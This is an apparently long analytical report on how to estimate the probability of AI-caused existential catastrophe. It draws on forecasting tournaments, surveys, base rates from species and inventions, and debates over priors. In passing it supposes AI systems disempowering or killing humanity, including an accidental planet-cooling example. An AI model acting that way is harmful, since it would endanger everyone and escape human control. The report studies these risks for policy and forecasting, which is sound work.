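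An earlier arrival could matter more than that, because it leaves more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. But participants in the collaboration disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. The organisers asked participants how their estimates would change if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some of those who expected less risk reasoned that an economy could grow that fast only if people had learned to control very capable AI.

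The superforecasters' repeated surprise at AI progress should still reduce confidence in their low figures. Someone who thought systems like today's were decades away probably spent little time imagining how they might cause harm. This is a reason to widen a prior based on the superforecasters' figures, but we can't determine from their forecasting record how far to raise its centre.

### What eight weeks of debate changed

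After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that superforecasters had given low answers because they hadn't absorbed the case for AI risk. The adversarial collaboration tested this. All 11 skeptics had answered below 1% in the tournament, and the organisers expected the 11 worried specialists to answer above 10%. The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with people who work on AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried specialist spent 31.

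| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried specialists | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried specialists lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to a milder kind of AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Only one cited a base rate, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

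Ignorance of the arguments is therefore a poor explanation for the skeptics' low figures, at least in this group. The skeptics could summarise the arguments but may not have appreciated their strength, though it's hard to say what further exposure would have helped.

Base rates seem to have contributed more to the disagreement than to the changes of mind. The skeptics pointed to how long new technologies take to spread and how many separate things would have to go wrong before everyone died. Many in the worried group thought base rates were of little use for something so new, and one said that because different reference classes lead to different priors, people should doubt very confident ones. But the worried group also started from a reference class, the fate of large mammals. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary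 claim was that AI would end a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would go on surviving alongside something cleverer than themselves.

A participant in the worried group described how this affects the arithmetic. Skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must happen for humanity to die out, while worried people multiply the probabilities of the things that must happen for it to survive. With four steps and an even chance at each, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives about 94%. Neither list is wrong in itself, but each treats one outcome as the default, and that choice largely determines the estimate.

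Survey answers already reflect the respondents' base rates. Someone who adjusts an estimate toward the skeptics' 0.12% adopts their assumption that the world changes slowly, while someone who adjusts toward the specialists' 20% adopts their comparison to humans wiping out the mammoths. Neither figure is independent of the priors in the earlier sections.

One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that the skeptics' refusal to change their minds was strong evidence. If an argument can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, the reader wrote, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. Another commenter had suggested that the worried side needs long arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while its opponents can simply point to the historical record. The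 first reader accepted this but replied that a position that's hard to argue for is usually less likely to be true.

This point has some force, but it relies on forecasting records from much shorter questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. The question about AI catastrophe ran for 77 years. The argument also counts against the skeptics, who failed to persuade 11 well-informed people, several of whom had strong forecasting records.

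People within each group probably share many of their errors. For both groups, one of the most informative things they could learn by 2030 was whether people they trusted had changed their minds. The organisers asked participants how their own estimates would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers (people who work on making AI systems pursue the goals we intend) halved theirs. The worried group would have become much less worried, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. Surveying more people who look to the same few colleagues does little to reduce the error they share.

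### Why 241 language models agree

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the general question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The standard deviation of their answers was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the 23 points among researchers.

If each model had made its own error with an SD of 2 in log-odds, the average of all 241 would have an error SD of only 0.13. That would place the ideal figure between about 9% and 11% with two-thirds confidence, and settle a question that has divided people for decades. The calculation fails because the models' errors are far from separate. When any two errors have a correlation of r, N answers contain as much information as

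N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of one half, the 241 models are worth two independent judges. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth 1.1.

We have good reasons to expect a high correlation. Developers train their models on overlapping text, which includes arguments about AI risk and published results of expert surveys. Kauk found references to surveys, polls, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of the models' explanations. Developers also adjust their models after this training, often in similar ways, which can make the answers more alike. Kauk thinks the 10% plausibly reflects an average of what people have written. Averages vary much less than the opinions that go into them, so we would expect a narrow spread from models that repeat an average.

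Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' estimates, although it raised the upper ends of their ranges. This also suggests that they mostly repeat a familiar figure rather than work one out. If someone reaches 10% from the published arguments and then finds that 241 models agree, that agreement mostly reflects the same arguments, which reached the models through researchers, surveys and training data.

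More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13% at the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as repetition of published estimates. Kauk raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that the more capable models' answers reflect some information about their own abilities, and suggests training models on text that leaves out published estimates to see whether the answers persist. Until someone tries this, the pattern is weak evidence. The difference between 7% and 13% is about 0.7 in log-odds, roughly the same as the effect of naming loss of control in the question to human researchers.

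### The case for using surveys anyway

Despite their faults, surveys are the only candidate that draws on knowledge of AI itself. Neither fossils nor a list of past inventions can tell us how developers train AI systems, whether tests can detect dangerous behaviour or how quickly companies would react to a warning. Survey respondents can consider all of these things, along with the base rates. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that expert judgement may be the best evidence available. He also urges analysts to express their uncertainty in other ways besides probabilities.

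Respondents' knowledge of AI is a strong reason to pay attention to surveys, but it supports treating their answers as estimates more than as priors, because an argument-based estimate is supposed to contain that knowledge. If the survey supplies it, the prior could come from a base rate elsewhere, and the person doing the calculation would not need to add their own reading of the same arguments.

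Even this arrangement can count the base rate twice. The researchers in the first example had already combined the book's 10% with their own 1% prior to reach 3.2%. If an analyst then shrinks that 3.2% toward the same 1% base rate, the result is 2.2%, which is too low. Real respondents differ in how much they rely on base rates, so the right correction lies somewhere between none and the full amount.

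Survey designers could reduce the problem by asking for two numbers. Respondents would first give the chance that a powerful new technology causes a catastrophe, knowing only that some well-informed people fear it will, and then give the chance for AI. The first answer would be much closer to a true prior, and the difference between the two would measure how much the arguments about AI had changed each person's estimate.

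## Matching the prior to the outcome, the period and the arrival of advanced AI

Shrinkage assumes that the prior and the estimate describe the same event, but often they don't. Someone might take a 10% estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and shrink it toward the natural rate of extinction per century. The two figures differ in outcome, in period and in whether the event requires advanced AI to exist. The formula still gives an answer, and readers can't tell from the answer alone that the prior and the estimate were mismatched.

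### Extinction base rates and existential estimates

Most base rates from fossils and past inventions are for extinction, whereas many argument-based estimates also cover permanent disempowerment. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and so is at least as likely, which makes an extinction base rate too low a centre for a prior about it. To correct the centre, we need a ratio:

r = P(existential catastrophe) / P(extinction)

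Suppose the extinction prior is centred on 2%, roughly the median after updating the Jeffreys prior on nine harmless categories of invention. The table multiplies this 2% by several ratios, then shrinks a 10% estimate of existential catastrophe toward each result, giving the estimate a weight of 0.2.

| Ratio r | Prior centre | Median after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.8% |
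| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 17.5% |

We can't use the record of inventions to choose a row. It contains no permanent disempowerments and no extinctions, so the Jeffreys prior would make r equal to 1 however different the two risks are.

Animals provide a slightly better guide. About half of all large land animal species died out after humans spread. If every surviving species has lost control of its future to us, r is 2. The chance that AI will affect us as humans affected large animals cancels out of this ratio, so averaging over apes or over all primates gives the same r. But humans hunted these animals, and a newcomer that wanted control but didn't hunt for food might disempower many species for each one it wiped out.

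A ratio for converting between the probabilities of extinction and existential catastrophe has to come from asking the same people both questions. Dividing medians from different surveys gives inconsistent results. General existential risk experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 4.75% for extinction from AI, and the worried specialists in the 2023 collaboration gave 20% for existential catastrophe, a ratio of about 4. Superforecasters in the tournament gave 0.38% for extinction, and the 2023 skeptics gave 0.12% for existential catastrophe, a ratio of about 0.3. One person couldn't coherently give those last two answers, because existential catastrophe includes extinction.

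The tournament did this for extinction and global catastrophe. AI experts thought a global catastrophe from AI was four times as likely as extinction, and superforecasters thought it was about 5.6 times as likely. The equivalent ratio in the historical and natural records is nearly 900, based on a chance per century of at least 10% for a global catastrophe and 0.0115% for natural extinction. By these forecasters' estimates, a ratio taken from plagues and wars would be roughly 150 to 220 times too high for AI.

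Even the claim that r is at least 1 depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. Greaves points out that, from an impartial point of view, it need not be a catastrophe if another kind of intelligent, sentient being replaced humans as the dominant species. Human extinction caused by an AI that feels nothing might not count either, if the AI then created large numbers of beings with good lives. Most people who give estimates of AI catastrophe probably don't have these exceptions in mind, but few surveys include a question about them.

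### Converting between periods

If the chance of an event is h in every year, the chance over T years is

1 − (1 − h)^T

The end of 2100 is 74 years away. The table converts four figures, the last two of which already cover long periods.

| Figure | Per year | Ten years | By 2100 | A century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.000115% | 0.00115% | 0.0085% | 0.0115% |
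| Baum's formula for 77 years of nuclear weapons | 0.43% | 4.2% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Global catastrophe, 10% a century | 0.105% | 1.0% | 7.5% | 10% |
| An AI estimate of 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 1.4% | 10% | 13% |

A probability "by 2100" and one "per century" differ by about a third, so confusing them does little harm. Confusing either with a yearly rate changes a small probability by a factor of 74 to 100, or about 4.5 in log-odds, which is nearly as large as the gap between the skeptics' estimates and those of the worried specialists.

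A rate per invention doesn't cover a set period, so anyone comparing it with an estimate of risk by a given date has to specify when the invention arrives and how long it stays dangerous.

The formula above also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is reasonable for asteroids but not for something that doesn't exist yet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, and that a dangerous system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year after it arrives. The total risk over the century after arrival is almost exactly 10%, which would be 0.105% a year if it were spread evenly. But the risk in the first year is 2%, about 19 times as high. If the first ten years pass without a catastrophe, the risk in the eleventh is only 0.24%, because a dangerous system would probably have caused one by then.

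Assuming a constant rate also means counting safe years before advanced AI arrives as evidence of safety, even though the absence of an AI catastrophe in the 1990s, for example, is no evidence of how advanced AI will behave.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel don't seem to expect the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe to be constant. If AI progress is rapid, their median answers imply that the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe is about 0.2% per year until 2050 and about 0.1% per year after that. If progress is slow, the chance is about 0.02% per year until 2030, 0.05% from 2030 to 2050, and 0.02% for the rest of the century. These rates are rough because they come from medians, but the later peak under slow progress is what we'd expect if the danger depends on when advanced AI arrives.

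### MacAskill and Ord on how unusual this century is

If the danger follows an invention, a few decades may contain much of the risk in all of human history. It can seem suspicious that we live in those decades. The philosopher William MacAskill turns this suspicion into a prior in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). He defines the most influential time as the one when a person who cares about the very long-run future would most want an altruist to have extra resources to spend directly.

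MacAskill takes the end of star formation, a trillion years away, as a possible end point for civilisation and gives civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. Its expected lifespan is then a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, ours has a 1 in 1 million chance. Counting only the first tenth of those centuries raises the chance to 1 in 100,000. He later restated the prior as 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries.

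Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill reckons that a randomised trial with a just-significant result supplies a factor of about 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about AI deserve much more. He argues that anyone who concludes that we live at the most important time in history should suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that it wasn't shuffled. After allowing for several ways in which our time is unusual, he settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%.

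Toby Ord replied in the comments that this argument's conclusion came mostly from its prior, and that a uniform prior was the wrong choice. Extinction or a permanent takeover rules out later events of the same kind, so early centuries should get more probability than late ones. He used the same rules that apply to harmless inventions. After 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens* without such an event, Laplace's rule gives about 1 in 2,000 for the next century, and the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 4,000. Ord thought counting lives was even better than counting years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the two figures to 5% and 2.5%.

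The choice of prior therefore determines how extraordinary the evidence has to be. With Ord's 2.5% as the prior, evidence with a Bayes factor of just over 4 is enough to raise the probability to 10%.

MacAskill objected that under Laplace's rule, the first person ever born should have given themselves a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even if they knew that billions would follow. He also objected that the answer depends on whether counting starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution. Finally, the rule gives the same probability to the permanent triumph this century of fascist values, utilitarian values or any other set of values, so with enough sets on the list, it becomes almost certain that one of them will triumph.

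Ord agreed that the rule was wrong for strength when the total population is known, and said he would use it mainly for events that prevent later ones. To handle the problem of too many hypotheses, he suggested first choosing the time span over which one would give the event an even chance of happening, then using the rule only to adjust for the time that has passed without it. This resembles Davidson's method of choosing a first-year probability before counting failures. It is a sensible fix, but the answer then depends mostly on the choice of time span.

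MacAskill also observed that his probabilities were about which century has the most influence, while Ord's were about whether a decisive event happens this century. By MacAskill's definition, a catastrophe that nobody could have prevented might strike in a century with very little influence. Mogensen (2023), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds important ambiguities in that definition and criticises both arguments in a later version of MacAskill's case.

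Ord's claim is the closer match for a prior about AI catastrophe because it concerns an event. He also rightly objects that the uniform prior leaves almost no chance of extinction in the next century merely because it assumes a very long future. However, he counts 2,000 centuries without advanced AI as 2,000 trials. His numbers may suit a prior about decisive events in general, but for AI in particular they repeat the mistake of using a constant rate, even when time is measured in human lives instead of centuries.

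### Which part of the risk each prior describes

Let A be the arrival of advanced AI within some period and C a catastrophe within the same period. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

The second half is the remainder. If C means a catastrophe caused by AI, the remainder covers only weaker systems, and if C means a catastrophe from any cause, it also includes pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. The candidate priors describe different parts of this equation:

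| Candidate prior | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Natural extinction rate | Part of the remainder, if C covers all causes |
| Newly capable species | P(C given A), for extinction |
| Earlier dangerous inventions | P(C given A), for extinction |
| AI researchers' general question | All of P(C) for AI, with no time limit |
| AI researchers' question about five outcomes | Roughly P(C given A), for "extremely bad" outcomes |
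| 2022 tournament | All of P(C) for AI, by 2100 |
| 2026 expert panel | Global catastrophe from AI, given the speed of progress up to 2030 |

Argument-based estimates also come in both forms. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Joe Carlsmith's case for AI catastrophe into an interactive calculator. The first step is that it becomes feasible, usually by 2070, to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and match or exceed human abilities. Later steps cover the incentives to build these systems, the difficulty of keeping them from seeking power, and people's failure to stop them. The median estimate implied by reviewers of Carlsmith's report was 9.15%.

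That median already accounts for the chance that such systems never become feasible, whereas the species prior assumes that the newcomer has arrived. Suppose a reviewer put the total risk at 9.15% and the chance of feasibility at 60%. The reviewer's risk given feasibility is then about 15%, and this is the number to shrink toward a base rate for species or inventions. The reviewer can multiply the result by 60% to get a new total.

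The panel's answers show how much the first factor can matter. For a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, the median expert gave 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. If q is the chance of rapid progress and we ignore everything in between, the combined figure is

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%

This gives 3.6% when q is 20% and 8.4% when q is 80%. People who agree about the danger in each scenario can therefore have priors that differ by a factor of 2.3 only because they disagree about the speed of AI progress.

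The calculation is only a rough illustration, because a weighted average of medians needn't equal the median of each person's weighted average. Suppose three experts answer 10%, 3% and 60% for rapid progress and 0%, 2% and 5% for slow progress. The medians are 10% and 2%, the same as the panel's. With q at 20%, the experts' combined figures are 2%, 2.2% and 16%, so the true median is 2.2%, not 3.6%. A proper calculation would combine each person's answers using that person's own q, then take the median.

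Leaving out the middle case also affects the total. If rapid progress has a 20% chance, slow progress 30% and something in between 50%, including a 5% risk for the middle case raises the total from 3.6% to 5.1%. The slow scenario describes AI in 2030, and a system that is only a capable assistant in that year could have far more capable successors by 2040. The scenario therefore doesn't represent a world without advanced AI, and its 2% risk can't serve as the remainder in the equation.

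### Evidence from 2026 about when advanced AI will arrive

In April and May 2026, the same panel forecast the arrival of AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This sets a somewhat lower standard of ability than this report's definition of advanced AI, but adds a condition on cost.

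If advanced AI arrives, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Multiplying the experts' probabilities by 80% gives a rough schedule for its arrival, which can be used to convert a rate per invention into a risk by a given date. The last column uses the 2% prior for extinction from the record of inventions and assumes that any catastrophe follows soon after arrival.

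| By | Chance that AGI has arrived | Chance of extinction from it |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 2050 | 40% | 0.8% |
| 2065 | 60% | 1.2% |
| 2100 | 80% | 1.6% |

AI was already progressing faster than some of the panel's forecasts implied. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled human working time) that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

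Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, and the new version, which includes much longer tasks, shows some abilities still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's earlier data, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), suggests that the trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. Uncertainty about how long people need for each task changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor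 of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reaches any given horizon by only about five months.

A larger doubt is whether these tasks represent real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. The companies' data implied horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If real-work horizons also doubled every four months, they would lag the extrapolations by nearly two and a half years. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so the lag could be much longer.

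METR's new tests also include work that is hard to score automatically and that advanced AI would have to do well. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Other forecasters think advanced AI is very close. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI itself caused most of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress much. Previously, the shortest timeline in the group gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. An AI that could replace every human researcher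 at an AI company would not necessarily outperform people in law or medicine, but it could speed up work on one that did.

On balance, the evidence since May supports earlier dates than the panel's, though Naam's figures are a good reason not to extrapolate dates directly from METR's trend.

### Counting the news once

Certainty that advanced AI will arrive makes more difference to estimates for shorter periods. The panel put the chance of arrival by 2100, P(A), at 80%, so certainty would raise it by only a quarter. For a catastrophe by 2039, certainty would raise P(A) from 20% to 100%, a factor of five.

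News about the arrival of advanced AI should normally change neither a conditional prior nor a conditional estimate. For example, a model completing a longer programming task doesn't make mammoths a more relevant comparison for AI. The clean method is to shrink the estimate of P(C given A) toward a prior for the same quantity, then multiply the result by the latest P(A).

Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance of extinction given advanced AI, has a prior centred on 2% for the same event, and gives the estimate a weight of 0.2. The shrunken median is 2.8%. With a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, the total risk by then is 1.1%, leaving out the remainder and any delay after arrival. News then raises the chance of arrival to 70%. The table shows the results of different ways of handling the news.

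| Treatment of the news | Risk by 2050 |
|---|---|
| Before the news | 1.1% |
| Multiply the shrunken 2.8% by 70% | 1.9% |
| Raise only the overall estimate, from 4% to 7% | 1.2% |
| Raise the overall estimate and the overall prior (from 0.8% to 1.4%) | 1.9% |
| Raise both, then raise the result again | 3.4% |

Raising both the prior and the estimate gives the right answer. The formula takes a weighted average, so if both rise by the same amount in log-odds, the result rises by that amount once, not twice. Someone who raises only the estimate loses most of the effect of the news, because the formula shrinks it along with the noise in the argument. The last row does count the news twice.

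Surveys need different treatment because respondents' answers already reflect their expectations at the time about the arrival of advanced AI. The 5% median from AI researchers in 2023 had no deadline, so an earlier expected arrival date alone gives little reason to change it. Estimates from a survey about a catastrophe by 2030 would go out of date much faster.

News about the speed of AI progress can also affect the second factor if, as the panel thought, rapid progress is more dangerous. Someone who uses separate risks for rapid and slow progress has already allowed for this and should change only q in response to METR's report. Someone who uses a single figure for P(C given A) may need to raise both that figure and P(A), because an early arrival makes a catastrophe possible sooner and leaves less time to prevent one.

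## Choosing among reference classes or combining them

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but "similar" could mean living in the same city, being the same age or driving the same model. The driver belongs to all of these classes, and each has its own accident rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The problem is mild for drivers because the rates are close together. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data. For advanced AI, switching the reference class from known extinction threats to newly capable species raises Freitas-Groff's average 50-year base rate from 0.005% to 6.7%, more than a thousandfold.

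Narrowing the reference class doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves fewer cases. "Inventions" has thousands of members, "inventions that well-informed people feared might end humanity" has a handful, and "inventions that can outthink their inventors" has none.

Some people conclude that no probability of AI catastrophe should guide policy. Others pick the class that seems to fit best, or combine several.

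### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using any probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who work on technology policy at Princeton, object to governments relying on forecasts of AI catastrophe, though not to forecasting as an academic activity or as a help to private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a number nobody can explain isn't one.

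Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count past cases, which requires a reference class. They accept that no class is uniquely correct and that choosing one is harder for some events than for others. The forecaster Philip Tetlock defends using reference classes even for events that look unique, such as a Greek exit from the euro, which he compares to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than a Greek exit. In their view, the main uncertainties are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and animal extinctions and past accidents provide no evidence about either.

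Another way to choose a prior is to calculate the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. For AI, the closest equivalent is a set of forecasts that assume a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of impacts, and it doesn't address loss of control.

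The remaining choice is a matter of personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three quarters of superforecasters answered 1% or less. The participants' written reasons were mostly informal speculation. For example, they suggested that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

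Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, a common reason for trusting their judgement, cannot reveal skill at judging tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. G therefore exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but the 1% floor affects only one forecast in a hundred and worsens G's score only slightly each time. By their calculation, F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Under the Brier score, another common rule, F would need about a trillion.

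These figures assume that F and G predict different events, so luck in which events each one gets affects their scores much more than the difference in skill does. If both predict the same events, the logarithmic rule requires somewhat more than 100,000 forecasts, about a thousand times fewer. That is still far more than a person could make on questions that take months to resolve, so the conclusion still holds.

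Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers zero for something that then happens. Forecasters who are unsure of a probability therefore do best by reporting the mean of their distribution, which can be well above the median.

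This last point is weaker than the others. The mean is the right number to use for a decision, as the example of the coin with either a 2% or an 11% chance of heads showed, so a government shouldn't worry if a rule leads people to report it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. They say they find those reasons less persuasive, and that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom.

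They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

### Decisions without a stated probability

Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for such events are useful, including for policy. One advantage is that it is easier to hold people to account for a stated probability than for a phrase like "a serious risk".

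A more basic reply is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to name a number. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, r the share of that risk a policy would remove, H the harm and c the policy's cost. If we judge the policy by its expected effects, it is worth adopting when

p × r × H > c

so the break-even probability is c/(rH). Take H to be eight billion deaths, and consider two policies with invented costs and benefits:

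| Policy | Cost, in equivalent deaths | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must report AI accidents | 1,000 | 1% | 0.00125% |
| A ten-year halt that delays medical advances | 50 million | 50% | 1.25% |

A government that rejects the reporting rule because it distrusts every estimate is acting as though the risk were below 1 in 80,000. Distrust of the estimates alone doesn't justify rejecting the rule, though the government may have other grounds, such as doubting that the rule would work.

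The example also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's position. Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, all lie above the break-even point for the reporting rule, so anyone who accepts that range can adopt the rule without settling on a figure. The break-even point for the halt lies well inside the range. Anyone who favours or opposes the halt on the basis of expected deaths is therefore relying on a particular part of the range and should be able to defend that choice.

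Narayanan and Kapoor go further than their argument supports when they say in their recommendations that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that people who think the risk can't be estimated have little basis for being so confident about what would increase it. The reader added that if policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high.

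Another commenter raised the harder problem that AI catastrophe has no natural baseline. The baseline for an asteroid impact is its probability if people did nothing, but people build AI, and companies work to make it controllable as part of making it useful. An estimate of 10% could assume that safety work continues as it is, speeds up or stops, and changing the assumption would change the estimate. Beard and colleagues meet this problem across the whole field and generally assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep reducing risks about as much as they do now. That makes estimates comparable, but a government considering a new rule still needs to know how the rule would change the risk.

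These replies don't refute the argument about legitimacy. Citizens can reasonably object when a government restricts them because of a probability it can't explain. But a government that does nothing may also expose people to a danger they reasonably believe is serious, so governments need to justify inaction as well as restrictions.

### Picking one class

The case for picking a class and staying close to its base rate comes from research on planning and forecasting, including the work by Kahneman, Lovallo and Tetlock that Freitas-Groff cites. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, describes some of the experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. In one, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish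 four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they said they had usually finished similar work.

The students would have done better to ignore their plans and ask what happened last time. Forecasters call this the "outside view", and they call reasoning from the details the "inside view".

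Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for homework but not for AI. He compares students' essays to balls drawn from one barrel. The earlier draws reveal a lot about what is in the barrel, and the next draw differs from them no more than they differ from each other. He says no one has a comparable set of past cases for self-improving AI, and that people who cry "Outside view!" are using the method's success with homework to stop others from examining their choice of reference class.

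Eliezer Yudkowsky calls arguing over which reference class AI belongs to "reference class tennis". One blogger put belief in transformative AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, and said that none of those beliefs had come true. The economist Robin Hanson put transformative AI itself in the class of past jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that AI resembled their class all along. Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and to make only weak, vague predictions.

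Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged at length with Yudkowsky's arguments. He saw the two views as ends of a continuum, and he cared about how well grounded a forecaster's concepts were. He thought concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed a track record before anyone put much weight on long chains of reasoning about them. Yudkowsky suggested listing the past events without their labels and asking how much they reveal about the new case. He thought the invention of farming would then reveal very little about AI.

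The barrel is a useful test for the priors in the earlier sections, and none of them passes. None of the inventions on Freitas-Groff's lists, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, has goals of its own, and the human effect on large animals is a single case. This is a good reason not to treat any one base rate as final, but base rates are still worth using, because Yudkowsky's weak causal predictions don't produce a probability, and anyone who turns them into one needs a starting point.

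Freitas-Groff makes a similar reply, since he offers his base rates only as a starting point. He finds the complaint about reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their base rates is itself informative. Comparing the classes also shows what someone must believe to reach a given figure. Only one of his classes, large animals after humans arrived, gives an extinction probability of around one half or more. Anyone who starts from that level therefore has to explain why AI is more like humans than like other apes, introduced predators or past inventions.

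Choosing only one class also throws away information. If someone thinks the species class is slightly better than the technology class and therefore uses only the species class, they are acting as though the technology class had no chance of being the better guide.

### Freitas-Groff's weights and averages

Freitas-Groff combines his classes with weights that reflect how plausible he finds each one. He gives the most weight to newly capable species, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. His averages for the first 50 years are:

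| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier technologies | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI accidents | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.03% |

(A geometric mean can't normally exceed the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. It does so for AI accidents because he replaced zeros with larger values before calculating the geometric mean.)

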